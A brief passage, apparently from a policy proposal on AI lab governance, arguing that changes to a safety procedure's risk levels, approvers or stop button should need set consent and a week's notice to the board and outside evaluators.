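Anyone who can rewrite the procedure can avoid its limits. Changes to the levels, the approvers or the stop button should therefore need the consent required in the bottom row, and the board and any outside evaluator should get a week's notice before the changes take effect. A chief executive and a compliant board could still abolish every rule, but employees and the evaluator would have a week to object.
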